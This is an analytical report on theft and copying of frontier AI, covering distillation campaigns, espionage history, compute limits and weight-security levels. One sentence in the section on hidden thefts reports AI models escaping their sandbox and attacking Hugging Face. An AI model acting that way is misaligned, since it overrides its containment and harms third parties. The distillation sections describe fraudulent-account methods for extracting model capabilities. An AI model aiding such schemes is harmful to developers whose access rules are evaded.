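American chip designers have lost secrets as well. The US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison* reports that Peter Kisang Kim took trade secrets from Broadcom before he left for a Chinese start-up. Kim admitted his guilt, and prosecutors established that he had consulted the stolen material in his new job. In that respect his theft was more complete than Ding's, though his sentence was shorter.

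These cases make it very plausible that a company with a long lead will attract thieves, and that most of those who get caught will be its own people. But we can't tell from them whether a shorter lead would have attracted fewer. TSMC and ASML have been ahead for years, so there is no recent period of a narrow lead for comparison. A fair test would also need to count failed attempts and account for how many skilled employees changed jobs.

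### How much theft stays hidden

The lack of a confirmed theft of frontier weights is decent evidence against dozens of clumsy thefts but weak evidence against one or two skilled ones, which are less likely to come to light. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each theft had a 20% chance of becoming public. If there had been three thefts, the chance that all of them stayed secret would be 51% (0.8³). With ten, it would fall to 11%. But if each theft had only a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten stayed secret would be 60%.

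The Ding case suggests that thieves may be unlikely to be exposed. Google, one of the world's most technically capable companies, records trillions of data points about its employees' activity every day, but it still needed an outsider to tell it what Ding was doing. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had been unusually blatant and that Google's work against insider threats was "horrific".

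Even a theft that a company detects may never become public. Fireworks had customers to notify, but OpenAI lost only its own information in 2023 and kept quiet. A company may worry about its investors and reputation, and may not want other hackers to know that the first one got in. The law doesn't always require disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its responsibility after its own models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But California's new law on frontier AI didn't require the company to report the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

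An American lab that wants tougher action against China has a reason to publicise Chinese theft and to say less about its own packaging errors. That incentive affects which cases the public hears about, but it doesn't make the lab's accusations false.

The record also depends on which cases prosecutors pursue. The first Trump administration's China Initiative brought mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin. The Biden administration ended it in 2022 and promised to pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways. When it charged Ding two years later, the attorney general and the director of the FBI both commented publicly. A rise in prosecutions could therefore mean more theft, or that officials were looking harder for it.

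The record is also skewed toward thefts from American companies. Only developers with frontier secrets can have them stolen, and those developers are American. If an American agency had copied DeepSeek's code, neither government would be likely to announce it. A count of known thefts would therefore make the leading country look like the only target, even if both countries were stealing everything they could.

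These problems would matter less if there were more cases. The size of the gap has varied enough since 2023 for a comparison, but the eight cases in the table are far too few, and several happened to companies that had no clear lead. NovelAI was a small business, Mistral was behind OpenAI, and Fireworks mostly earns its money by running models. The cluster of cases in 2026 is also hard to link to the size of the gap, because AI companies had by then become much larger and more famous, with more contractors and customers, and more reporters watching them.

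A better test would also count failed attempts and separate those by the Chinese state from those by freelancers and criminals. Court cases and newspaper reports can't supply those figures. Intelligence agencies and the labs' security teams see many of the failed attempts, so they could start compiling the figures, but an agency that published its count would be telling Beijing which of its attempts had been noticed.

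## What the distillation campaigns show

Distillation is the best-documented case of followers drawing on a leader at scale. A company that distills a rival's model has to send its questions to servers that the rival or a cloud provider runs, whereas spies try to leave no trace. American developers can study those requests, and they have published more about distillation than about any other kind of copying.

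### What a copier can learn from answers

Someone copying a model can ask it questions that target one skill, such as fixing faulty code, and discard the bad answers before training on the rest. Helen Toner heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) traces distillation to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. She notes that companies routinely distill their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models.

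Coding and mathematics should transfer well because a written solution shows most of the steps, and the copier can check that it works before training on it. Broad factual knowledge should transfer more slowly because each answer contains only a few facts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, describes the benefits as "very jagged". Lambert thinks they can be massive when a lab lacks a full training process for a skill.

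Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding tests than on abstract puzzles, as one would expect if they had learned from American answers. But CNAS, a Washington think tank, points out that Chinese labs may instead have focused their limited resources on the skills that earn money.

Many American developers hide the reasoning their models produce before answering, because it is especially useful for training other models. Copiers try to get around this by asking a model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. They get a plausible account of how someone could reach the answer, which may differ from how the model reached it.

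A copier can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, labs mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for this stage, and the big gains in ability come from the stage itself. A better-prepared model solves more of the problems, which gives it more successes to learn from, but the lab still has to run the training.

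Distillation doesn't give the copier the weights, because the developer's servers send back only text. The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, and very different weights could produce similar answers, so nobody can reconstruct the weights from the answers. The answers also contain no record of the training data, the practice tasks or the failed experiments. Toner concludes that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training but can't be used to steal a whole model.

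### What Anthropic saw

Suspicion of DeepSeek goes back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company taking large amounts of data out of OpenAI's service. In February 2026 three American developers publicly reported attempts to distill American models. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to do so "through new, obfuscated methods" (Defense One, 2026). Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not say who was behind it.

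In the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' questions with ordinary customers' questions.

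MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, and in a later phase it tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had about 150,000. It used Claude to grade answers. It also had Claude write acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

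Anthropic could see the questions, accounts, payment methods and network addresses. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, and later checked the timing against the company's published product plans. This is good evidence of who asked the questions, but Anthropic couldn't see what the labs did with the answers or how much their models improved as a result.

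Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the three labs and has long supported export controls. It argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, so people are wrong to take that progress as proof that the controls don't work. The traffic records alone can't show how much the progress depends on American models.

The number of exchanges gives only a rough idea of their value. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that they totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used at one stage of training R1. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it took one to four billion tokens from Claude, less than that one R1 dataset. The comparison is much more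 informative for MiniMax. All these figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service.

### What the US government added

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The memo named no companies. According to The Tribune's *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms*, the administration promised to share intelligence with American developers, help them coordinate, and look for ways to hold those entities accountable.

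Kratsios also wrote in the memo that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals, though they can appear to on selected tests. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he also argued their abilities might not hold up over time. If he is right, copying has narrowed the real gap by less than the test scores suggest. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that Kratsios's claim had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, and gave the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

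The most specific accusation came on September 8, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. It named six companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) give these details:

| Company | Period | American models | What it was after |
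|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, writing and specialised work such as law |
| Moonshot | From mid-2025 | Claude and GPT | Software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Improvements to its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Not given | Claude, among others | Reasoning steps and data for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Not given | Reasoning and coding |
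| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models. They also criticized DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek itself had said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

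The agencies are better placed than any one developer to see whole campaigns. A copier can spread its questions across several American companies and cloud providers, so that each sees only its own part. Amazon's cloud service, for instance, promises customers that it won't show their questions to the model's developer. The agencies can combine reports from many companies with their own intelligence.

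The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker charge than saying that Beijing ordered them. Each of the six companies has an obvious commercial reason to copy, whatever its government wants. The agencies also serve an administration that is trying to preserve the American lead, and The Next Web observes that advisories like this one usually appear shortly before talk of sanctions.

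### China's reply and the law

The Chinese government has mostly answered by attacking its accusers' motives. In April its embassy in Washington objected to "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S." and said China took intellectual property seriously, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). In September an embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

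Anthropic and the US agencies acknowledge that distillation by itself is a common and legitimate technique. The American complaint is mainly about false accounts and getting around a ban on access. The embassy does not answer that complaint in its reported statements.

The charge of hypocrisy is harder to dismiss. American labs trained their models on text from the internet, often in violation of the websites' terms. After Anthropic published its accusations, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* answers that copyright holders can sue American labs in American courts. It adds that Chinese companies have ties to their country's military, which gives the US a security interest however its own labs have behaved. American companies also build on Chinese models. The maker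 of the coding tool Cursor acknowledged basing its latest product on a model from Moonshot, though Moonshot had published that model openly.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic decided that the campaigns breached their terms of service, which Toner describes as a violation of contract. It is less clear whether the methods break American law. Lohn told the congressional commission in April that it was uncertain whether the laws on hacking, digital copyright or economic espionage prohibited them. According to Just Security, the hacking law may fit best, because the copiers used fraudulent credentials to get past restrictions. Toner adds that recreating a competitor's training data might count as taking a trade secret by improper means. Even if the case were strong, the law would be difficult to enforce against people in China.

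A House committee unanimously approved a bill in April that would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible. It would also authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Lohn thought the Senate's version, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, might be too weak to deter theft.

The earlier Just Security analysis recommends starting with the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, and moving to full sanctions only if the copying continues. Zhipu has been on that list since January 2025. The agencies say it still took billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026, so listing alone seems unlikely to stop distillation.

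### How much it narrows the gap

According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the September advisory credits distillation with narrowing the performance gap while cutting what Chinese companies spend on research and compute. The agencies describe distillation as the core of how these companies develop models, which suggests they think it contributes a great deal.

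Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that they follow so quickly. She thinks several other factors matter at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese scientists and other kinds of theft. She also warned that focusing on distillation could draw resources away from those other threats. Lohn's testimony did not estimate how much of Chinese models' progress came from theft, but he said the models were impressive regardless.

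Just Security calls for sanctions but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any campaign improved a model. CNAS explains that an analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and nobody outside the lab has the model or the data. The two training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

CNAS therefore relies on indirect evidence. It argues that these companies compete in a cutthroat market, so distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't helping them. It also quotes Fudan University researcher Wang Xiang, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

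Labs' willingness to pay for distillation shows that it is worth more to them than it costs, but it costs very little. If the labs that copied Claude paid $15 per million tokens, they spent between $2 million and $6 million, based on Lambert's estimate of how much they took. A lab would readily pay that for a few weeks of progress, so its willingness to pay doesn't show that it gained six months.

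The Institute for Progress's estimate of six and a half months may be too high for distillation alone. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without drafting, which includes distillation, theft, published research and gossip. The average gap since 2023 has been seven months, so all forms of drafting together would account for six or seven months. If the other forms contribute anything, distillation accounts for only part of that.

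Some of the disagreement about distillation may come from people trying to explain different things. Chinese labs' own work could account for most of their models' ability, even if training on American models' answers accounts for much of the last few months of catching up. An official asking why the gap is so small would then give distillation more weight than an engineer asking why the models are good.

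How easily a lab could replace what it copies also matters. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* suggests that Chinese labs distill because it is far cheaper than paying experts to write examples, and that Chinese experts could write them instead. CNAS interprets the small size of China's industry for expert-written data as a sign of dependence. The two observations are compatible, because the industry may stay small while distillation is cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access for good would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

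Many of the sceptics benefit from distillation or work on models that compete with closed American ones. Zyphra and the Allen Institute both use distillation. These sceptics know the technique first-hand, but a crackdown could make their work harder.

### Does a wider gap make copying more rewarding?

Distillation needs a better model to learn from. As a follower catches up, the leader's answers contain less that the follower's model couldn't have produced, and once the two models are level, the follower learns almost nothing by imitation. Most of the reward for distillation therefore disappears as the gap closes, although a lab short of chips might still pay to use the leader's model for routine jobs such as cleaning data, and a lab that had caught up overall might still trail in one skill.

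This is more direct evidence than the record of theft for the warning that a lead attracts copying. But keeping the lead small wouldn't necessarily prevent copying, because in the simple model *C* is close to zero for distillation, which makes distillation worthwhile at almost any gap.

The campaigns also seem to have grown more than the gap has. The agencies trace DeepSeek's campaign back to late 2024, and by mid-2026 they had found five more companies doing the same. Google saw such attempts increase in the year before February 2026. Better detection and the growing usefulness of the models may each explain some of the rise.

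When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, evidently expecting to learn more from the stronger model. This is rare evidence of how a copier responds to a better model. But Anthropic didn't report a rise in total traffic, so we can't tell whether MiniMax also tried harder to copy Claude.

Whether the reward keeps growing as the gap widens depends on how well a weak model can learn from a much stronger one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the models had learned its style and confidence but had gained little ability on tasks the training examples didn't cover.

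DeepSeek got much better results in 2025, when it used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models on them. One of these, about a twentieth of R1's size, scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by reinforcement learning without R1's examples, it scored only 47%. A small model can therefore learn much from a far larger one, at least in subjects where most of the skill can be learned from written steps.

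Other research has found limits to distillation. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models with three billion weights or fewer often learned more from short, simple reasoning than from the long reasoning of strong models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) at Apple found that improving the teacher helps the student only up to a point, and can then make the student worse. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha and colleagues (2025) got better students from QwQ-32B than from R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests.

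These limits mostly apply to student models far smaller than those of Chinese labs. A lab seven months behind probably still gains from a stronger teacher model, as MiniMax seems to have thought. A lab several years behind might have models too weak to learn from the leader's answers, but nobody has published a test of such a gap between two frontier developers.

A follower could also bridge a wide gap in stages. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020) found that a small image-recognition model learned better when a medium-sized model first learned from the large one and then taught the small one. An older American model or a Chinese model could be the intermediate teacher. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects strong open-weight models to remove the need to use Claude or GPT as teachers, and suggests they may be easier to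 distill from because developers can modify them. CNAS notes that once one Chinese lab has absorbed an American model's abilities, the others can freely distill from that lab's model.

Suppose the US would be 13 months ahead if nobody copied its models, and distillation removes half of that lead, in line with the Institute for Progress's estimate. The US would keep six and a half months. If it doubled its underlying lead to 26 months and distillation still removed half, it would keep 13. If the stronger models were harder for Chinese models to learn from and distillation removed only 30%, it would keep about 18. Distillation would have to remove 75% of the longer lead to bring it back to six and a half months, and none of this research suggests that student models learn proportionally more as the teacher's lead grows.

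Distillation is also unlikely to help the follower overtake the leader. Epoch AI lists three ways for a lab with little compute to become more efficient: copying a leader's innovations, training on the outputs of the leader's models, and developing better methods and data of its own. The first two mainly help the lab catch up, and only the third gives it a chance to overtake.

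## Whether a country that is behind can use what it steals

A country may learn little from the secrets of a rival that is far ahead, just as a small AI model may learn little from a far stronger one. Economists call the ability to use knowledge taken from others absorptive capacity. It consists of skills, equipment and experience, and it largely determines *u*, the share of stolen knowledge that a country can use. If *u* falls as the gap widens, a larger lead provides some protection against the effects of theft.

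However, doubling the lead makes a successful theft less rewarding only if it more than halves the share of the stolen material that the rival can use. A rival that is six months behind and can use 60% of what it steals gains 3.6 months. If it were twelve months behind and could use only 30%, it would still gain 3.6 months.

### What the Stasi's informants were worth

The best measurements of what a country gains from stolen technology come from East Germany. The Stasi, its secret police and spy service, kept an electronic register of the technical information its informants sent from the West, and the register survived the regime by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the register to estimate how much the spying helped East German industry.

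In an earlier version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe 189,725 items that 2,968 informants supplied between 1968 and 1989. Half the informants supplied four items or fewer, but one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344. Stasi staff tagged each item with keywords such as "optics" or "IBM". Glitz and Meyersson matched the most common keywords to 16 branches of industry to count how much stolen information each branch received every year.

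They compared these counts with productivity, meaning how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. They tested whether an industry's productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more after the Stasi had delivered more information about that industry. They accounted for how far behind each industry started and how much research each country did, which they measured by patent applications because consistent figures for research spending don't exist.

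Something else might have driven both the spying and the productivity. For example, the Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway. To guard against this, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only informants who were already active at the start of the period, and again using the dates when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. They also checked the productivity gap between West Germany and other developed economies, which the information the Stasi stole shouldn't have changed, and found no effect.

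Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A ratio of 35%, for instance, would have been about 30%. When the flow of stolen information to an East German industry rose by one standard deviation, its productivity gap with West Germany shrank by about seven percentage points on a logarithmic scale. A few high-quality items produced most of the gain.

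The spying also displaced some of East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the whole effort a failure because secrecy clashed with the openness that good science needs. Glitz and Meyersson agree that the spying damaged research but still count the programme as a success.

The study found that stolen information did more for East German industries that were already close to West Germany's level. This supports the idea that a wide gap makes stolen information harder to use. However, the study compared industries within one country, and they differed in more than how far behind they were.

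Electronics is an awkward case. The industry was very far behind but still gained a lot from espionage, probably because the Stasi stole so much for it. About two thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could match to an industry concerned electronics and computers. In 1989 the industry's productivity gap was 416%, more than twice the average, but by their 2017 estimate it would have been 562% without espionage. Even so, espionage only slowed the industry's decline. In November 1986 the electronics and optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered a sample and some of the manufacturing technology in 1988, which only partly met the request.

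Stolen information rose from 6,740 items in 1979 to 15,658 in 1988, while Western countries were tightening their embargo on technology exports. That fits the argument that export controls push countries that are behind towards theft.

### Weapons that resist copying

The Soviet Union had more trouble. It often couldn't build on what it stole and ended up in technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017). One explanation, argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), is that advanced weapons have become so complex that a country can't copy them from stolen plans alone.

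A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Adding components creates more ways for them to interfere with each other, and the tolerances are tiny. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

Much of the knowledge needed to build such a machine is tacit, meaning people acquire it by doing the work and can't fully write it down. It is also spread across an organisation. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, so a spy or defector could bring only a fraction of what they knew. Even the country that invented something can lose this knowledge. When the US wanted to make more of a material for its nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, it found few records and almost none of the original experts. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

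A country that steals a technology may also lack the machines to make it. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring in the US Navy how to make quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines weren't accurate enough. Then, in the early 1980s, it bought suitable machines from a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan that broke Western export rules to sell them.

Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers' attempts to match a rival's weapons. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its naval command had held back research on some of the necessary technology. It still produced comparable ships within three to five years, partly because its steel and chemical companies could apply what they already knew. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, with far better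 access to foreign technology than Germany had had and a huge cyber espionage programme. Twenty years later, its J-20 was still inferior to the American F-22.

In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli said that experience takes a long time to build, however much a country wants it. He was answering political scientists, who usually objected that a country with enough determination would succeed. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the previous decade, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

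Robert Farley made a more specific criticism in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019). He accepts the argument for stealth aircraft but thinks many important weapons are much easier to copy. Whether a country has cruise missiles, ballistic missiles or even nuclear weapons depends mainly on whether it decides to build them. He points out that *Dreadnought* rearranged existing technology, so it was a different kind of invention from the F-22. He also thinks Gilli and Gilli neglect legal barriers, such as export controls, which may account for part of China's delay.

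Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that China was behind in engines and aerospace software as well as stealth. They noted that an engine with a 0.1% chance of failure isn't good enough for a single-engine fighter.

In 2026 the J-20 began entering service with the Chinese-made WS-15, which on paper is more powerful than the F-22's engine but is not yet proven reliable, according to 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines*. A former Australian intelligence analyst writes for the Lowy Institute that outsiders generally underestimate how fast China's armed forces are modernising. Gilli and Gilli seem to have been right that copying the F-22 would be slow, but the protection was temporary, lasting about two decades after the F-22 entered service.

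### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet spies had much more success with the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, and Ted Hall, an American who volunteered as a spy at 19, both worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. They and others passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to Moscow. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the American plutonium design.

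The Soviet Union could use this material because its physicists were among the best in the world. Two spies separately gave it the plutonium bomb design, which reassured scientists who worried about American disinformation and had reason to fear execution if the test failed. It also had an official American history of the project, published within days of Hiroshima, which explained the general approach and the problems to expect.

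Espionage also helped the Soviet Union get around a shortage of good uranium ore, after the Western allies had tried to corner the world's supply. With the poor ore it had left, separating enough uranium for the simplest type of bomb would have been slow and expensive. But the ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the spies had supplied a design for a plutonium bomb. Stolen training methods could similarly weaken chip controls by letting a country do more with the chips it has.

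Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved Soviet scientists. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), put it at two to three years, although he thought the scientists could have built a bomb on their own within a few years of 1949. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Michael Gordin wrote that it was an open question whether the scientists saved any time, because checking everything they received was so laborious, but he accepted that the intelligence spared them a great deal of uncertainty.

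Holloway's estimate seems more plausible, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. If he is right, the Soviet Union would have been six or seven years behind the US without espionage, which removed 33% to 43% of the American lead. Even a modest saving may have had large consequences. Stalin supported North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the US from intervening.

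The American secrets were still usable despite a lead of six or seven years. Absorptive capacity depends on what a country's scientists and factories can do, and a country can be years late with an invention and still be able to copy it.

### A finished product in a file

Stolen model weights are easier to use than stolen plans for a bomb or a jet engine, because the weights are the finished product, while a bomb or an engine still has to be built. The thief also benefits from thousands of small decisions the developer's researchers made in training the model, without having to understand any of them.

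The thief needs software to run the model. If it didn't steal the developer's software, its engineers would have to work out the model's structure and write a program to run it. They might also have to adapt a model designed for one company's chips to run on another's. Chinese labs already run very large models of their own, so this would probably delay them by weeks rather than years.

Improving a stolen model takes more know-how than running it. A lab could train it further on new data, as companies routinely do with open-weight models. Building a successor also takes judgement about data and experiments. Researchers acquire that judgement over years, so hackers can't steal it along with the model.

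Chinese labs probably have enough of this judgement to make good use of what they steal. They train strong models on their own and trail the frontier by months. In that respect they are more like Soviet physicists in 1945 than Chinese engine makers in the 1990s. Widening the lead from seven months to 24 wouldn't by itself change what their researchers can understand.

The know-how is also becoming easier to steal. Lohn told the congressional commission that a country with stolen designs for an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips, would still struggle to build one and keep it running. That takes decades of experience, which has mostly been in engineers' heads. Companies are now writing down much more of what their employees know so that AI agents can use it, and hackers can copy those records. AI labs that use agents in their research may be among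 the most exposed.

### What a thief could do with few chips

A shortage of chips is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of skill. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic, Huawei, the Chinese technology company, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also cites an estimate that if the US tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China. That is lower than the 16-fold advantage 80,000 Hours gives for today, so both figures are evidently rough.

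Even a small fraction of China's chips would be enough to run a stolen model for some purposes. Suppose the model's weights take up two terabytes and each chip can hold 140 gigabytes. The weights alone would need 15 chips, and one copy might need 32 once working memory is included. If each copy could handle 50 tasks at once, 10,000 chips would run about 300 copies and 15,000 tasks. That could give a spy agency the equivalent of 15,000 hackers or analysts working day and night.

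Serving a whole economy would take far more chips. If 100 million people each used the model for an hour a day, it would handle an average of more than four million tasks at once. That would require about 2.7 million chips, and more at busy times of day. These numbers are invented, but the two uses differ so much that better estimates would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

A government could find 10,000 chips without much difficulty. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, those servers would contain 50,000 chips. The government could also reassign chips from a Chinese model to the stolen one.

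The need for secrecy would also push a thief towards small-scale use. A Chinese company that sold access to a stolen American model would risk exposing the theft, because customers might recognise the model from its answers. A government that used the model only for hacking, weapons research or its own AI research could keep the theft secret.

A thief that wanted to reach more users could distill the stolen model into a smaller one, which Covino and Delaney call "take and transfer". This would work better than distilling it through customer accounts, because someone with the weights can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, while a customer usually sees only the words it outputs. Nobody could cut off the thief's access, either. But distillation still requires a minimum amount of compute, as Anthropic notes.

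Chinese companies have also used American chips abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia. When Anthropic wrote this in May 2026, US export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. A new rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

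The rule could slow some Chinese labs considerably. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these data centres, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The rule allows for licences, so Moonshot may not lose all access.

The rule would have a mixed effect on theft. A lab that fell further behind would save more time by stealing a finished model, but it would have less compute for building a better one from it. The rule would do little to stop a government from running a stolen model in secret, because the government would be unlikely to use rented servers in another country, where their owner or American investigators might find the model.

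### How a stolen model ages

A stolen model doesn't improve unless the thief improves it. Meanwhile, the leader builds better models, and the thief's own labs catch up with the copy. Suppose a rival six months behind steals the leader's best model, and both countries keep advancing at the same pace. The copy is at first six months ahead of anything the rival has built. After six months, the rival's own models are as good, so the copy no longer gives it any advantage.

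If the lead had been 12 months, the copy would have stayed useful for a year. Adding up the advantage month by month gives 21 (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) for a six-month lead and 78 (12 + 11 + ... + 1) for a 12-month lead. Doubling the lead therefore makes a stolen model almost four times as valuable to a rival that only wants to run it. The simple model of theft, which assumes that the value rises in proportion to the lead, understates the temptation to steal in this case.

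One month after the theft, a stolen model is one month behind the leader's, however large the original lead was. For hacking, this gap may matter more than how the stolen model compares with the thief's own, because the leader can use its newer models to find and fix flaws that the stolen one would exploit.

A stolen model falls behind only as fast as the leader's models improve. If the US used a two-year lead to pause for a year, a copy of its best model stolen at the start of the pause would still match the best American model at the end. A country that plans to use its lead to be more cautious therefore needs its best security in place before it slows down.

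A single theft might let a rival catch up. Without further thefts, though, a rival short of compute would tend to fall behind again, because its later models would depend on the chips it had to train them.

Stealing a model that can do AI research could have a more lasting effect, because the thief would keep the methods and models it developed with the copy even after the copy was out of date. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks such a theft could wipe out any lead.

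Compute also limits how much a stolen model can help with AI research. Anthropic argues that better methods come from experiments, which need chips, so having more compute leads to having better methods. The argument supports Anthropic's case for chip controls, but it is hard to see how AI researchers could do without experiments. To make up for a 16-fold disadvantage in compute by research alone, the country that stole the model would have to use it to find methods that cut the compute needed by a factor of 16 and that the leader didn't also find. The leader would be running the same model, and soon a better one, with 16 times as many chips.

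A thief would gain most from a stolen model if the leader delayed using that model for its own research. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new model for research, which gives a thief with the same model time to use it first, but two weeks is too short to matter much. If the leader waited a year, the thief could spend that year trying to catch up by having the model do research, with few chips but without competition from the leader's copies.

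## Whether a country that is ahead can protect what it has

A leader can lower *p*, the rival's chance of stealing its models, by protecting them better. How much lower depends on the attacker, so RAND (2024) sorts security for model weights into five levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. The report draws mainly on interviews with 32 people from government, AI companies and the security industry.

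### Five levels, by attacker

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and never on staff laptops; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; a programme to catch disloyal staff |
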